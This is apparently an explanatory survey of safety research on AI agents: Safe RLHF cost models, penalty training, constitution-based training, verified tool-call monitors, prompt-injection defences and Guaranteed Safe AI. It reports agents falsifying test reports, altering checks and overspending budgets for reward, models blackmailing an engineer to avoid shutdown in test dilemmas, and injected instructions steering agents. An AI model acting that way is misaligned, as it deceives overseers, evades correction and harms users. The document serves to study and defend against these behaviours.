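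The cost comes from a network that learns from human labels. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, people mark which of two answers is more harmful and also label each one safe or unsafe. For a prompt x, a more harmful answer y₁ and a less harmful answer y₂, training minimises

−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂c(x, y₂)),

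where c is the cost, s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the other. The remaining terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

The language model is then trained with the Lagrangian method, using a limit on expected cost and a multiplier that is adjusted using a moving average of the cost model's scores. Another term keeps the language model close to its starting version.

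This budget has a weakness that the robot examples lacked, because safe answers have negative costs and can offset harmful ones. If the average cost is limited to zero, nine answers at −1 allow one at +9. Later methods tighten the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor from 2025 replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and another from 2026 constrains the distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. But if the cost still comes from a network trained on labels, a guarantee about cost gives little assurance about kinds of harm that the labels missed.

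### Does safety training carry over to other tasks?

Shen tested this with a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where breaking a stated rule earns more than any way of keeping it. In the report tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report, and it can score higher by altering the checks or reusing an outdated report. In the spending tasks, it divides resources across several periods and can earn more by exceeding the authorised total.

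One version of the model trained on the task reward alone, and another lost 1 point in any run that contained a violation. For an ideal learner, such a penalty works if it exceeds the gap between the best reward with a violation and the best without one. Shen built the tasks so that this gap can be calculated or bounded, which the designer of the delivery robot could not do. The table shows how many attempts included a violation.

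| Training tasks | Test tasks | Before this training | Reward alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Reports | 1 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Reports | Spending | 29 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Reports | New spending tasks | 39 of 62 | 46 of 62 | 39 of 62 |
| Spending and external requests | Requests with a separate limit per account | 33 of 96 | 78 of 96 | 15 of 96 |
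| Spending and external requests | Software releases with changing rules | 21 of 64 | 30 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Spending and external requests | Releases with changing rules and permissions | 37 of 64 | 35 of 64 | 28 of 64 |

The model that learned not to falsify reports overspent about as often as the original model. Its perfect record on reports was only a small improvement, because the original model had falsified a report only once in 48 attempts. The penalty mainly stopped the reward from teaching a shortcut that the original model had hardly used.

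Shen mostly compares the penalised model with the one trained on reward alone, and by that measure the penalty helped in every row. The comparison is fair for a developer who is going to train on task reward anyway. Training on reward alone can do harm even when shortcuts are uncommon. When only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation, a model trained this way eventually committed a violation in 47 of 48 attempts on the external-request task.

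On tasks or rules that training hadn't covered, though, the reduction in violations compared with the original model ranged from zero to two-thirds. These results give a developer little basis for predicting which rules will carry over. A larger model might generalise better, but Shen did not test one.

The agents also had the rules in their instructions and still broke them, much as a person who knows a spending limit may exceed it to earn a bonus.

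### Do reasons carry over better than cases?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models at Anthropic. Its main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that this gap in the training was largely responsible for the bad behaviour.

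They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test. A model judge had checked that the assistant behaved well in every one. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model judged such dilemmas poorly. When the example answers also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

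In the most efficient training set, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, and the assistant answered in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave. The AI faced no dilemmas of its own. This set worked as well as one 28 times larger that resembled the test, and it gave better results on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

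In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This suggests that a principle can cover situations that no list of cases includes, but it doesn't establish a limit on how often the model will misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests is no guarantee. They also don't claim that these methods stop a model from learning to cheat when the reward encourages it, which is what Shen's tasks measured. Claude wrote and revised much of the training material, so the material could contain any blind spot Claude had about ethics.

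### Checking tool calls

When a language model acts through tools, a program can check its actions, because each tool call consists of a name and some arguments, such as "cancel reservation RES123". Yet many test environments state the rules in the model's instructions and don't enforce them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes airline tools that carry out any correctly formatted call, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error.

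*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns such rules into logical formulas. One formula allows a cancellation only if an earlier call has checked the same reservation and found that none of its flights has departed. The agent first writes a plan with branches for different results. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. Because the agent may deviate from its plan, a monitor also checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule.

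Across 207 tasks and four language models, SOTERIA had no violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 90% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 47% for the best alternative. The monitor provided most of the safety. In one test on 50 airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations from 13 to 10, and the complete system with the monitor had none. The plan helped mainly by showing the agent another way to finish after the monitor blocked a call.

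The score is perfect partly because the monitor enforces the same rules used to compute it. He et al. also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The score therefore shows that the monitor works, but it is much weaker evidence that the formulas match the airline's written policy.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured that gap by scoring their system against a separate encoding of the policy. A language model converts the written policy into rules, and a simpler program checks the rules for defects before they take effect. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules. One of these had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on all tools until the user was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication. With the remaining rules applied, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell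 from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Nearly all the remaining violations came from parts of the policy that the rules didn't cover.

Yu and colleagues also tested the system against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Their main defence was a rule that the agent may not send or pay anything to a recipient unless the user has named that recipient or, in banking, the recipient appears in the payment history.

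| Setting | Successful attacks, no checks | With checks | Ordinary tasks completed, no checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The rule makes the agent much less useful in team messaging. A user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted, which means following a link the user never named. The rule cannot distinguish this from some attacks, so it blocks both.

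Some designs from 2025 get their permissions from other sources. Progent has a language model write permissions for each request. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, it cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't identify the recipient's account. CaMeL tracks what each piece of data may be used for. Yu and colleagues report that it stopped all attacks for some models but reduced task success by 3 to 32 percentage points.

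A proof can help when permissions interact. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may delete files A and B once each. The first permission covers one deletion of B, the second covers one deletion of A, and the system counts each deletion against the first permission that fits. Suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer delete B, but it can delete A twice. Agenra uses the proof checker Lean to test whether a change still allows every legitimate sequence of actions. In a set of 51 changes, it approved all 21 harmless ones and none of the other 30.

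Agenra treats safety as a separate question, because a change can keep legitimate work possible and still be unsafe. Its proofs assume that the tools behave as described, and its monitor can enforce only rules that someone has written. *ActGov* (2026) uses a logic solver to search draft policies for gaps and conflicts before an administrator approves them, but the solver can find only gaps that its formal description of the agent's actions can express.

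### Rules that no program can check

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements for an airline and retail assistant, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Ordinary program checks could enforce 93 of them (74%), and all but five of those 93 needed only simple checks.

That share probably overstates how much of safety in general can be formalised. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks and found only five with checkable rules that applied across tasks, all for agents with a narrow job. They drew two of their three cases from these five and had language models write the requirements for the third. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had rules of this kind.

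The requirements that programs couldn't enforce were about tone, invented information, following a procedure, and common sense. For example, one rule forbids the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could enforce this by blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing.

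Honesty is even harder to check, because an agent can make a false statement without calling a tool. In four of the five successful attacks in Yu and colleagues' travel test, the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker had chosen. A permitted tool call can also harm someone. In another run, the agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had named for a different purpose. The check allowed this because the written policy did.

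A program can decide whether a payment goes to an approved account, whether a file lies in a permitted folder, or whether a command is on a list. It can't yet decide in general whether an answer is honest or whether it will hurt the person who acts on it. A model judge can estimate both, but no one has proven a limit on its errors.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending model-based guarantees to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. In its design, a *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. In Fulton and Platzer's car example, these three parts are the equations of motion, the rule that the gap must not fall below zero, and the theorem prover.

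The main objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where scientists still don't know what much of human RNA is. Making proofs easier to produce would not help, because they would still need an adequate world model.

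Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37% after 10,000 steps. Someone also has to justify the value of ε.

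Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that good enough world models are possible. That seems plausible, but such a model might exist only in the weights of a neural network, in a form that no person or verifier could use. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest requiring the AI to be safe across a whole range of human behaviour instead. As with pessimistic shields, this could leave the AI with few permitted actions. For example, a chatbot that had to be safe whatever its users did with its answers would struggle to explain how to use a kitchen knife, because a user could apply the advice to hurt someone.

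The third reply, which supporters of verified car controllers also give, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

There is less dispute about narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automated controllers, and *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. The dispute is mainly about general-purpose systems, where both the specification and the world model are problems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, so a robust definition would need a very detailed world model.

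One compromise they suggest is a specification written in logic that uses neural networks to recognise concepts people can't define exactly. A network that recognised harm would have to learn it from examples or human judgements, much as the cost model in Safe RLHF does. A proof could then show that the chatbot never gives advice the network classes as harmful, but it couldn't show that the network's classifications are correct.
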